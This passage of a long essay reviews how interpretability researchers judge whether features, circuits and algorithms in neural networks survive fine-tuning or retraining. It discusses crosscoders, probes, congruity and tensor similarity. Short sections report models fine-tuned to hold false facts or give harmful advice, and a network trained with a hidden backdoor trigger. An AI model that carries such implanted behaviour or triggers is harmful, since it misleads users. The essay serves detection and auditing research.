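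The team also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They added selected chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the features that mattered could be identified with Latent Scaling but not with the score.

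These corrections remove much of the error from the tool. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they still cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs. The refusal features from *Feature Drift* could be a case of this. If a direction already exists in the base model but is inactive on harmful requests, a crosscoder could learn a "harmful request" feature that has this direction in the chat model and zero length in the base model. Latent Scaling would correctly show that the feature does not fire on those inputs in the base model, even though its direction already existed there.

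### Finding small changes

A crosscoder can also have the opposite problem and miss a narrow change entirely. If fine-tuning affects only a few rare features, they contribute little to the total error, and the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features on what the models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this by reserving 80% of the feature list for features that may differ between the models. They also train these reserved features to predict the difference between the two models' activations without using the shared features. Their training text includes responses written by the two models, which makes the models' differences more visible.

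The method was tested on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have known peculiarities, such as accepting a false fact or giving harmful advice. It found a feature that affected the relevant behaviour in all ten. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and one BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four.

A method designed to find differences between models might also produce false ones. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, every reserved feature had nearly equal lengths in both, with one model's share of the combined length always between 0.492 and 0.506. This result rules out the crudest false positives, but the test is easy because identical copies have identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text would be a harder test, since the activations would change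 without any particular peculiarity to find.

Kassem and colleagues also added the directions they had found to the base models' activations. One model had been fine-tuned on the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and the direction of one of its features made the base model produce text endorsing the claim too. Other directions made base models produce harmful advice, which the researchers interpret as evidence of a capability that was present but normally inactive. So a feature can look specific to the fine-tuned model even though the base model's later layers already respond to its direction.

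A direction that makes words about ovens and heat more likely might have a similar effect in any version of the model, so the base model may not have represented the false claim about baking. Sometimes the effect differed between versions. One model had acquired a preference for cats, but the corresponding direction made the base model talk more about animals in general.

### The elephant with one more attribute

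Probes, SAEs and crosscoders all compare activations, but fine-tuning can also change which features later components read. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, for example, Bushnaq imagines a language model with features for a thousand animals, such as "elephant" and "giraffe". The model stores them in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, so each animal's direction is a mixture of attributes. Later layers can still read "elephant" from the activations, even though the model has no elephant direction separate from those attributes.

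One participant in the discussion imagined fine-tuning a model with an old circuit for "afraid of mice" that recognises elephants as big, grey mammals. If the new training data contains nothing about animals' fears, there is no reason for fine-tuning to alter this circuit. But circuits that form during fine-tuning might recognise elephants as big, grey mammals whose name scores highly in Scrabble. This raises the question of whether the old and new circuits read the same feature.

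By most of the matching rules described so far, the old and new circuits' features match. If each of the four attributes has its own perpendicular direction, the old circuit reads along (1, 1, 1, 0) and the new ones along (1, 1, 1, 1), where the last number is for the Scrabble score. The cosine between these directions is 0.87, and the word "elephant" activates both because it has all four attributes.

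Calling them the same feature could mislead someone who wants to remove it. If the activation for "elephant" is (1, 1, 1, 1), erasing the part along the old direction leaves (0, 0, 0, 1). The old circuit's reading falls from 3 to 0, but the new circuits' reading falls only from 4 to 1, which leaves them a quarter of their signal. A developer who tested the edit only on facts from before fine-tuning would think the model could no longer recognise elephants.

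Calling them different features avoids this mistake but hides the three attributes the circuits share. Because of this overlap, changing how the model represents "grey" would affect both circuits. The number of features can also grow quickly. If ten more attributes were available and each new circuit could use any combination of them, there could be 1,024 different elephant features.

A reply in the same discussion points out that the problem also arises in models that aren't built from attributes. Fine-tuning might shift an ordinary elephant direction slightly to reduce interference with other features. New circuits would then read along the new direction while old ones kept reading along the old one. If every such shift produced a different feature, hardly any feature would survive an update, and researchers would have to relabel the whole network.

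The reply recommends showing the two as related but distinct. Here, that means reporting that the circuits share three attributes and that only the new ones read the Scrabble score. This would warn the developer about the incomplete edit while keeping what researchers already know about the old circuit.

The difference can be hard to find. If the model already represented Scrabble scores before fine-tuning, its activations for "elephant" might not change. An SAE, a probe or a crosscoder trained on those activations would then find nothing new. To discover the extra condition, a researcher would have to compare the edges into the circuits, or switch off the Scrabble attribute and see which circuits respond.

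## The same algorithm carried out by different components

Fine-tuning can change what a component computes while leaving it in place. New components can also take over the steps that old ones carried out. On one view, this changes nothing important, because a mechanism is an algorithm and the components only run it. If a backup head did exactly what name mover 9.9 used to do, at the same point in the computation, then on that view the model would still have the same mechanism for moving names.

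### Multiple realisability

Hilary Putnam defended a view like this about minds in the 1960s. He argued that pain can't be one physical state of the brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain and its nervous system is very different from ours. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it relates to other mental states. Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different kinds of physical state can play its role. Jerry Fodor extended the point to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). A payment can be a coin, a cheque or a string of wampum, so an economic law about payments isn't a law about any one kind of physical object.

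*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small recurrent networks that track with 100% accuracy whether a sequence has contained an even or odd number of 1s. To find the units that carry the running answer, the researchers copied the activations of a set of units from one sequence's run into another's and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The running answer is therefore multiply realised, and the algorithm may be too, but these numbers don't show how each network updates its answer.

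### How coarse a description can be

The main objection is that any two things count as the same under a vague enough description. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that philosophers had described minds coarsely and brains finely. People and octopuses share a state of hunger only if we ignore how differently they behave when hungry, and their brains might match too if we described them just as loosely.

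The name task has the same problem. If the mechanism is defined as whatever "raises Mary over John", it survives almost any ablation that leaves the answer intact, even when head 10.7 only suppresses "Mary" less than before.

Putnam later went further in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary physical system runs every simple algorithm of a certain kind, if we may choose how to label its states. For example, a rock passes through three slightly different physical states in three seconds. On this view, if we label the first and third X and the second Y, the rock runs an algorithm that passes through states X, Y and X. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a real implementation would also have passed through the right states if conditions had been different. For neural networks, this means testing a proposed algorithm with interventions.

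Interventions help only if the labelling is limited in some way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that is close to Putnam's. Under mild assumptions, every circuit for a task counts as implementing a given algorithm if researchers may use any mapping between the two, however complicated.

Sun and Toneva also describe two extremes. The coarsest description of a network has a single step, "compute the answer", and fits every network with the right outputs, so a network that still gives the right answers after rewiring always counts as having the same mechanism. The finest description is the network's own circuit, with every unit matched to itself. It fits no other set of weights, so any change to the circuit's weights counts as a new mechanism. A claim that an algorithm survived rewiring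 therefore needs a description between these extremes, and researchers should choose that description and the permitted mappings before they look at the rewired network.

### Heads that change jobs during training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, tracked the name task through the training of the Pythia models. It found that individual heads gained and lost functions while the models continued to do the task. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head, which helped to continue sequences (for example, following "Thursday" with "Friday"), lost this behaviour late in training, just as a different head was getting better at it.

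To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team first worked it out in the finished model. It follows the same broad steps as in GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name through S-inhibition to the answer, except that copy suppression heads help the name movers with the last step. For each step, the researchers calculated

importance = (effect of ablating the expected heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could play that part)

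For example, if cutting the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers lowers Mary's margin by 1.2, and cutting every earlier head's signal to them lowers it by 2, the S-inhibition heads' importance score is 60%. These scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed stable after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed function.

This is good evidence that the same kinds of head remained responsible for most of the algorithm. It's weaker evidence about the rest of it, because an importance of 60% leaves 40% to other heads, whose roles could have changed. Tigges and colleagues also tested only for the finished model's algorithm. They studied just one model family on simple tasks, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might give different results.

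Their findings also show that whether models carry out the same algorithm depends on how finely it is described. All these models find the repeated name and output the other one, but not all by the same finer steps. Copy suppression lowers the score of the right name in GPT-2 small, but it helps in Pythia because it mostly lowers the score of the wrong one. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, though larger Pythia models do.

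### Different circuits in the same network

A circuit search can return different components even when the network hasn't changed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. They ran the search three times for each model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

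The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences are weak evidence that a model copies rare and common words in different ways, because connections that the search found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between bands. Searches within a single band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation comes from the search.

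This can happen because the search method tests one connection at a time and deletes it if the output hardly changes. Suppose two connections feed an OR gate, so that either is enough. The search deletes whichever connection it tests first and then has to keep the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this. On the main task, the tests could have missed specialisation that affected accuracy by less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

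Because the weights never changed between searches, this study shows that a difference between two circuits is weak evidence that one set of components replaced another. The loss of head 4.6 as a name mover is stronger evidence, because Tigges and colleagues measured what the head itself did.

Conversely, two circuits could look equally good because of connections that belong to neither. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search deleted. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

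### One algorithm in three language models

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) try to separate the algorithm from its implementation. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a sentence for the model to label.

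According to Gao and Gao, heads in the middle layers first write each example's class into the vector at its label. At the new sentence, later heads called readers match the sentence's class against the stored classes and copy the matching labels. By default, the readers attend to the start of the prompt and favour no label. When some label has appeared twice, a separate signal weakens this default, so they attend more to the labels. Heads called brakes suppress the most recent label. Two interventions distinguish the stored class from the label itself. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt changes the answer by changing what the readers copy, while replacing one example with a sentence of the other class does so by changing what they match on.

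Gao and Gao regard some of these parts as forced by the architecture. For instance, attention always has to go somewhere, so the readers need a place to put it when they aren't copying a label. They expect every transformer that does the task to have the forced parts, and would reject their account if another model lacked them. They expect training to determine the rest, which does vary:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
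|---|---|---|
| Layers with readers | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Heads that compute the new sentence's class | Two identifiable heads | Spread over many |
| Share of the readers' effect that passes through the last layers | About two-thirds | None detected |
| Prompts without a repeated label that still get a label | 10% | 67% |

The forced parts are the weakest evidence that the models share an algorithm, since any transformer that learned the task would have them. For the same reason, finding them after rewiring wouldn't show that the old algorithm had survived. The brakes are more informative because the architecture doesn't require them, yet all three models have heads that work this way. In Llama, removing the 24 brakes together raised the margin for the right label by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

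It's also debatable which differences are only differences in implementation. If "pass the label through the last layers" is a step of the algorithm, Llama runs a different algorithm. The last row of the table shows a difference in behaviour, which is hard to treat as an implementation detail. Some links also weren't tested in all three models.

Components that fit the same description aren't always interchangeable. In Qwen, removing 17 of the 20 main readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. Making the other three readers four times as strong reduced the drop only to 0.46 nats. The 17 must have supplied something the three lacked, so "copies the matching label" doesn't fully describe what each reader does.

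### Several algorithms in one network

The comparisons so far assume that researchers can tell which algorithm a network runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly, and each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average. The evidence therefore does not single out one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability.

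One circuit in another of their XOR networks has only 24 readings, so it's possible to see where they come from. Call its neurons N1 and N2 in the first hidden layer, and N3 and N4 in the second. The published readings imply that the activations are ordered like this:

| Inputs | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | High | Middle | Middle | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | Middle | Middle | Low | High | 1 |
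| Both 1 | Low | Low | High | Low | 0 |

To read a neuron as a logic gate, we choose an activation boundary and count anything above it as 1. Two readings of N1 fit the data: it means "not both" if the boundary lies between low and middle, and "neither" if the boundary lies between middle and high.

Suppose N1 means "not both" and N2 means "neither". Here are two ways to read the rest of the circuit:

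| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | 0 only if N1 is 1 and N2 is 0, so it means "inputs equal" | The opposite of N1, so it means "both" |
| N4 | 1 if N1 or N2 is 1, so it means "not both" | 1 if N1 is 1 and N2 is 0, so it means "exactly one" |
| Output | The opposite of N3 | A copy of N4 |

In the first reading, the output depends on what N3 computes, and N4 has no effect on it. The roles are reversed in the second reading, where N4 computes the answer. Both readings give the right answer at every step on every input.

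The other 22 readings arise in similar ways. Half of all the readings come from exchanging the meanings of N1 and N2. Some of the rest differ only on combinations of values that never occur. In the first reading, for example, the output could be "not N3" or "N4 and not N3". These differ only when N3 and N4 are both 0, which no input produces.

An intervention could produce that combination. It could also separate the two readings in the table, because changing N4 while holding N3 fixed should affect the output only under the second reading. The search for readings used activations on ordinary inputs, so it couldn't separate them.

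Méloux and colleagues also ran a search that did use interventions. For each of 56 XOR formulas, they looked for neurons that behaved like the formula's intermediate steps when activations were copied between runs. Four formulas still passed this test perfectly in the network with the 24-reading circuit. Two of them are "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", and they match the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. Many people would call these one algorithm, so the number of algorithms in a network depends on how finely one describes them.

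As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search with interventions. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody knows whether language models have as many competing explanations, because they can't be searched exhaustively.

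This makes before-and-after claims harder to establish. If a researcher finds algorithm X before rewiring and algorithm Y afterwards, both might fit both versions of the network, in which case only the researcher's explanation has changed. If the researcher finds X both times, X might be so general that it would fit many other networks too. It would help to test X and Y on both versions and on a network known to work differently.

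### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a single explanation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate the answer with a test called congruity:

1. Find the circuit for the task in each model. Alter components outside the circuit to make variants that should still run the same algorithm.
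2. Run the models on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's, in both directions. A poor fit means a large distance.
4. Score 1 if a variant of the first model is at least as close to another variant of that model as to a variant of the second. Otherwise score 0. Do the same starting from the second model.
5. Repeat this n times, add up the scores to get s, and calculate

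congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models run the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own family about half the time. The total s is then about n, and congruity is near 1. If variants are always closer to their own family, s is 2n and congruity is 0. For example, if ten rounds give scores of 9 from the first model and 8 from the second, s/n is 1.7 and congruity is 0.3. Since step 3 allows any linear map, a linear change of coordinates between the models doesn't count as a difference.

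Sun and Toneva first measured congruity between transformers whose algorithms they knew. They built the transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that count, with 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. Congruity can therefore indicate that two algorithms are related but not the same.

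On the name task, average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. Earlier circuit studies also found that models within each family shared a circuit, and that the circuit differed between families. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they ran the same algorithm. A good control would be a task that both families are known to solve the same way.

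The theory behind the test also explains why coarse descriptions are a problem. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation's compression as the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. They prove that

distance between interpretations ≤ compression of the first + compression of the second + distance between activations + error terms

For a very coarse description the compression is large, so this bound allows two models with nearly identical activations to have very different interpretations.

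Congruity would show whether rewiring changes a network's activations by more than variants of one version differ from each other. The result would depend on how much the researcher alters the variants. If they barely differ from the version they were made from, they will always be closest to that version, and even harmless retraining will give a congruity near 0. If they differ a great deal, the researcher could miss a real change of algorithm. The researcher should therefore include a control, such as further training on ordinary text that leaves the task's circuit alone.

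### Tensor similarity

Congruity depends on the inputs that researchers choose. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure that uses only the weights. It works for networks whose layers multiply weighted sums of their inputs, instead of applying functions such as ReLU. Each output is then a polynomial, and the weights that determine it form an array called a tensor. For two networks with outputs f(x) and g(x), tensor similarity is

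similarity = E[f(x)g(x)] / √(E[f(x)²] × E[g(x)²])

Here E is the average over all inputs when each input number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. For a network with several outputs, the researchers sum the products over the outputs. They calculate these averages exactly from the weights, without running the networks on any data.

Suppose a small network computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) with one hidden unit. After rewiring, it has two hidden units, one for x₁² and one for x₂², and subtracts the second from the first. Both versions compute x₁² − x₂², so their similarity is 1, even though their weights look quite different. If the network then loses the second unit, it computes only x₁². The product of the original and new outputs averages 2, and their squares average 4 and 3, so the similarity falls to 2/√12, or about 0.58.

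Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that a similarity of 1 means that the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive scaling factor. Their claim that this checks whether two networks have the same internal logic is too strong, because computing the same function over all inputs is necessary for running exactly the same algorithm but not sufficient. In the example, "multiply the sum by the difference" and "subtract one square from the other" are different steps, but the measure can't distinguish them.

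Covering all inputs can still reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. The two cues from earlier, p and q, agree on 95% of inputs. A network that outputs p and one that outputs q have a correlation of 0.9 on the usual data, but their tensor similarity is 0 because the cues are independent in the bell-curve inputs. But tensor similarity also gives weight to inputs that may never occur. If p and q always agreed in practice, a similarity of 0 would exaggerate the difference.

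The team tried the measure on one network before and after it learned a hidden trigger. The network recognised digits in photographs of house numbers. During further training, a tenth of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label "9". The network learned to answer "9" to 96% of images with the diamond, while it still classified 81% of clean test images correctly. To measure how clearly the change showed up, the researchers subtracted the average similarity between old and new checkpoints from the average similarity within each group:

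| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison works best but requires knowing the trigger in advance.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on all ten digits, continued training without the 9s until it forgot them, and then brought the 9s back. By tensor similarity, the output for "9" after relearning grouped with the versions from before the forgetting rather than with the version that had forgotten. This suggests that much the same function returned. The measure is designed to ignore which hidden units compute a function, so the result doesn't show whether the same units computed it again.

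### Applying the tests to a rewired network

The two tests should respond differently to some kinds of rewiring:

| Effect of rewiring | Congruity | Tensor similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different steps with the same outputs on all inputs | Should be low | 1 |
| A new response to inputs outside the test set | Could miss it | Below 1 |
| Loss of a backup that was completely idle | Probably little affected | 1 |

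The first prediction for congruity is based on the hand-built models that sort or count. The last row matters for safety claims because a network that has lost its backups may behave normally until something else fails. Researchers would have to ablate the primary components in both versions and compare the results.

Researchers could learn more about the algorithm by applying tensor similarity to separate parts of a network. If the corresponding parts of two versions all compute the same functions, the versions carry out the same steps at that level of description. As with feature directions, researchers would first need to align the parts' outputs, because retraining can change the coordinates used between parts without changing the computation.

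Sun and Toneva's main experiments compare different models rather than one model before and after rewiring. Nissen Gonzalez's team compared successive versions of individual networks, one of them a two-layer language model, but didn't prune and retrain any. Their measure also doesn't apply to GPT-2, Pythia or most other current language models.

The corrupted and restored name circuit in GPT-2 small would be a good first test of congruity, because Chhabra and colleagues already know which heads changed and what those heads did afterwards. If congruity tracks the algorithm, it should be low between the original and corrupted models and high between the original and restored ones.

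## Choosing an identity criterion

Researchers call two features or mechanisms the same mainly so that they can apply what they know about one to the other. They may want to reuse an explanation, a prediction or a probe, and each requires something different to stay the same.

### Which criterion suits which task

To explain how the intact GPT-2 small answers "Mary", a researcher needs to measure each head's causal role while holding the rest of the network fixed. Judging heads by whether the answer survives their ablation would make the name movers look unimportant, even though they supply most of the support for that answer.

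A prediction of an ablation's effect has to include compensation, which an explanation of the intact model leaves out. The relevant causal role is therefore what each component would do after the intervention. Using direct effects alone would put the damage from removing the name movers nine times too high. Adding up the effects of separate ablations would predict less than half of the actual loss from removing the name movers and backups together.

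A developer who wants to reuse a probe after an update needs the two classes it separates to stay in the same place relative to the probe's direction and cut-off. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests. The 450 training prompts use alarming words in safe requests too, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the same developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1.

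The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.027. If each class formed a round cloud of points, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes after a turn of θ degrees, or 82% to 86% for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the turn was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, so it couldn't affect the probe's score. Directions built from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned about as far, so the update's effect was not specific to harmfulness.

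A developer who judged by direction alone might have retrained eight probes that still worked. Relying on the AUC alone would also have been a mistake, because the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the same cut-off, they flagged 38% to 68% of these requests on the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text.

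A claim that a concept is gone needs a much looser criterion than reusing a probe, where the risk is accepting too weak a match. A strict criterion could miss a surviving version of the concept. If features are identified by location, the place-name neurons that Lo and colleagues pruned from DistilBERT are permanently gone, however well the retrained model labels places. To test a claim of removal, anything that tracks the property should count as the same concept, in any layer and along any direction, whether or not the model currently uses it.

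Applying a finding to another model usually means comparing the two models' algorithms, since location and raw direction have no shared meaning across separately trained networks. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), trained networks often match a high-level algorithm only after a translation, such as a rotation of their activations. Sun and Toneva hope to use such comparisons to save work by studying a small model in place of a large one with the same interpretation. On the name task, they conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B.

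That may be right for the broad steps, but finer findings may not carry over. For example, the smaller model's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads that larger Pythia models have. Circuit size doesn't reliably carry over either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two attention heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but three in both a smaller and a larger Qwen model of the same family.

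### One criterion, several, or none

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to holding that one criterion is correct for all purposes. They argue that a network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which a researcher's explanation should match step by step. Two networks would then have the same mechanism if they contained the same explanation. This view is appealing because it means researchers can be right or wrong about more than a network's outputs.

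This criterion is hard to apply when the coordinates between layers change but the network's computation stays the same. If the match has to be literal, the explanation no longer fits. If researchers may translate between the two sets of coordinates, the explanation fits both versions, but the old probe can still fail on the new one. The criterion could therefore be correct for explanations and still give the wrong answer about the probe. Researchers would also have to decide which translations to allow, because the theory doesn't specify them.

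On the rival view, the criterion depends on the purpose. Williams and colleagues argue that the most useful way to divide up a network may differ between controlling its outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception. Philosophers of science have made similar arguments about brains. In *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, Craver (2004) questioned the common assumption that a psychological kind must be split in two if two different mechanisms realise it. He later argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type always depends partly on convention. If so, we can find both name movers and backups in GPT-2 small without having to recognise two kinds of name moving.

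Researchers should choose the criterion before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they want. The purpose of the study determines which criterion to use, but only the experiment can show whether the feature meets it. If a developer decides that the probe must catch 90% of harmful requests at its present cut-off, testing it on the updated model will show whether it does.

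Others might prefer to report how similar two things are instead of whether they are the same. This suits features that split or drift, and algorithms that are related but different, because a yes or no answer loses information. But any two features are similar in some respect, so reporting a degree of similarity still requires choosing a criterion. In Tsatsos's study, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 and AUC barely fell, but neither number measures whether the model uses the feature. The developer also eventually needs a yes or no answer to decide whether to keep the probe.

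The purpose-relative view is the most convincing of the three. Under this view, degrees of similarity are the right thing to measure and report, with a threshold added when someone must make a decision.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

If the answer depends on the criterion, people who disagree about whether a feature is the same may only be disagreeing about a word. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers discusses William James's example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People can agree on every movement and still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because they mean different things by "go round". Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word, giving each side's meaning its own label, and checking whether any disagreement remains.

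Suppose that adding a vector along direction d makes a model refuse an ordinary request. After fine-tuning, the feature whose firing profile matches that of the original refusal feature lies along direction e, 60 degrees from d. A researcher who identifies features by direction says the refusal feature is still along d, while a colleague who identifies them by firing profile says it is now along e. If they use separate labels, they agree that d is the same-by-direction feature and e is the same-by-firing feature.

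They can still disagree about what an experiment will show. Each expects the old findings about the refusal feature to apply to whatever they count as the same feature. If someone adds the old vector to the fine-tuned model, she predicts a refusal. He predicts that the vector will push only half as far along e, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the model may comply. Running the experiment would show whose criterion led to the better prediction, though both predictions could be wrong, since fine-tuning may have changed how later layers respond.

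If researchers agree on a feature's direction, its firing profile and the effects of every intervention, but still disagree about whether it is the same feature as before, they disagree only about what "same feature" means. That can still matter in practice. Chalmers points out that how a law or contract applies can depend on what a term means. Similarly, if a developer has promised that a concept is "gone", whether the promise was kept can depend on what "gone" means.

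### What a finite experiment can certify

*Same behavior, different mechanism* offers a theory of when interventions can establish a claim about a mechanism. The claim's rivals are all the mechanisms that would make it false. For each rival, we can calculate how much evidence an intervention would provide against it on average if the claim were true. The information distance, D*, is this average for the rival that is hardest to rule out, using the best available mix of interventions.

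Researchers can certify the claim only if D* is above zero. If D* is zero, some rival would produce the same results, or results as close as one likes, in every permitted experiment, so more data can't help. If D* is positive and α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim, the average number of interventions needed is at least

log(1/α) / D*

With a 5% risk, log(1/α) is about 3.0, so a D* of 0.01 requires at least 300 interventions.

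It follows that sampled interventions can never certify that two mechanisms are exactly the same. A mechanism that differs from the original by a tiny amount makes the claim false, and the smaller the difference, the less evidence each intervention provides against it. D* is therefore zero. "The same to within this tolerance" can have a positive D*, and so can "different by more than this tolerance". (Comparing the weights would prove exact sameness if they were identical, but after retraining they won't be.)

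The paper's main application is to circuit size. Copying the activations of a set of components from one input's run into another's can change the second run's output to match the first's. Circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set for which this happens more often than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 90%, circuit size varied between two and four units across the 30 equally accurate recurrent networks described earlier.

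Certifying a small gap takes many interventions. By the formula, showing that a set beats 90% takes at least about 1,260 interventions if it succeeds 92% of the time, and about 5,200 if it succeeds 91% of the time. Circuit size can also change for trivial reasons when success rates are near the threshold. In one language model, the size at a 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A slight fall and rise in the best pair's success rate would be enough to cause this, so a change in circuit size is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

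The researchers also audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down each claim in advance, in the form "at most k heads suffice", along with the candidate sets of heads and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, and every certified set passed again on fresh prompts. However, they copied heads' outputs only at the last token, so these claims don't cover steps the model carries out at earlier tokens.

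The audits show that claims of this kind can be tested with a predictable amount of work, but not how to certify that a mechanism has survived an update. The claim "at most three heads suffice" is true if any three heads suffice, so fine-tuning could replace all three and a second audit could still certify it. To show that the circuit is the same, researchers would have to name the original heads and test those.

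Claims of removal are even harder to establish because they cover every candidate. In the audits, certifying that no pair of heads was enough took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model, and a concept could be spread over far more than two components.

### What to state in an identity claim

In another paper titled *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. They searched ten well-known interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. An audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders worked mainly from titles and abstracts, where such a section would rarely show up. One assumption Lin and Liu list is that intervening on one circuit doesn't activate a dormant parallel one. The backup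 heads suggest that this assumption is false for the name task.

An identity claim should begin with the level of description, because two models may both find the repeated name without both using duplicate token heads to do it. It should also specify the inputs, since two features can fire together on news text but separately on lists of cities, and the interventions, including what replaced the ablated output and whether later components were free to compensate.

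The tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as no change. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends fixing a small tolerance in advance when judging whether a circuit preserves a model's behaviour. Sampling error also matters. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, reading circuit size directly from success rates led to accepting claims that were wrong by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

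A baseline shows how much the measurement varies when the network hasn't changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on unchanged models with resampled data and found substantially different circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. If repeated searches of the original model average 0.43, then an index of 0.43 between circuits from the original and fine-tuned models is no evidence of change.

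Finally, researchers should report any criteria that gave a different result, because a later reader with another purpose may need one of them.

### An invented probe example

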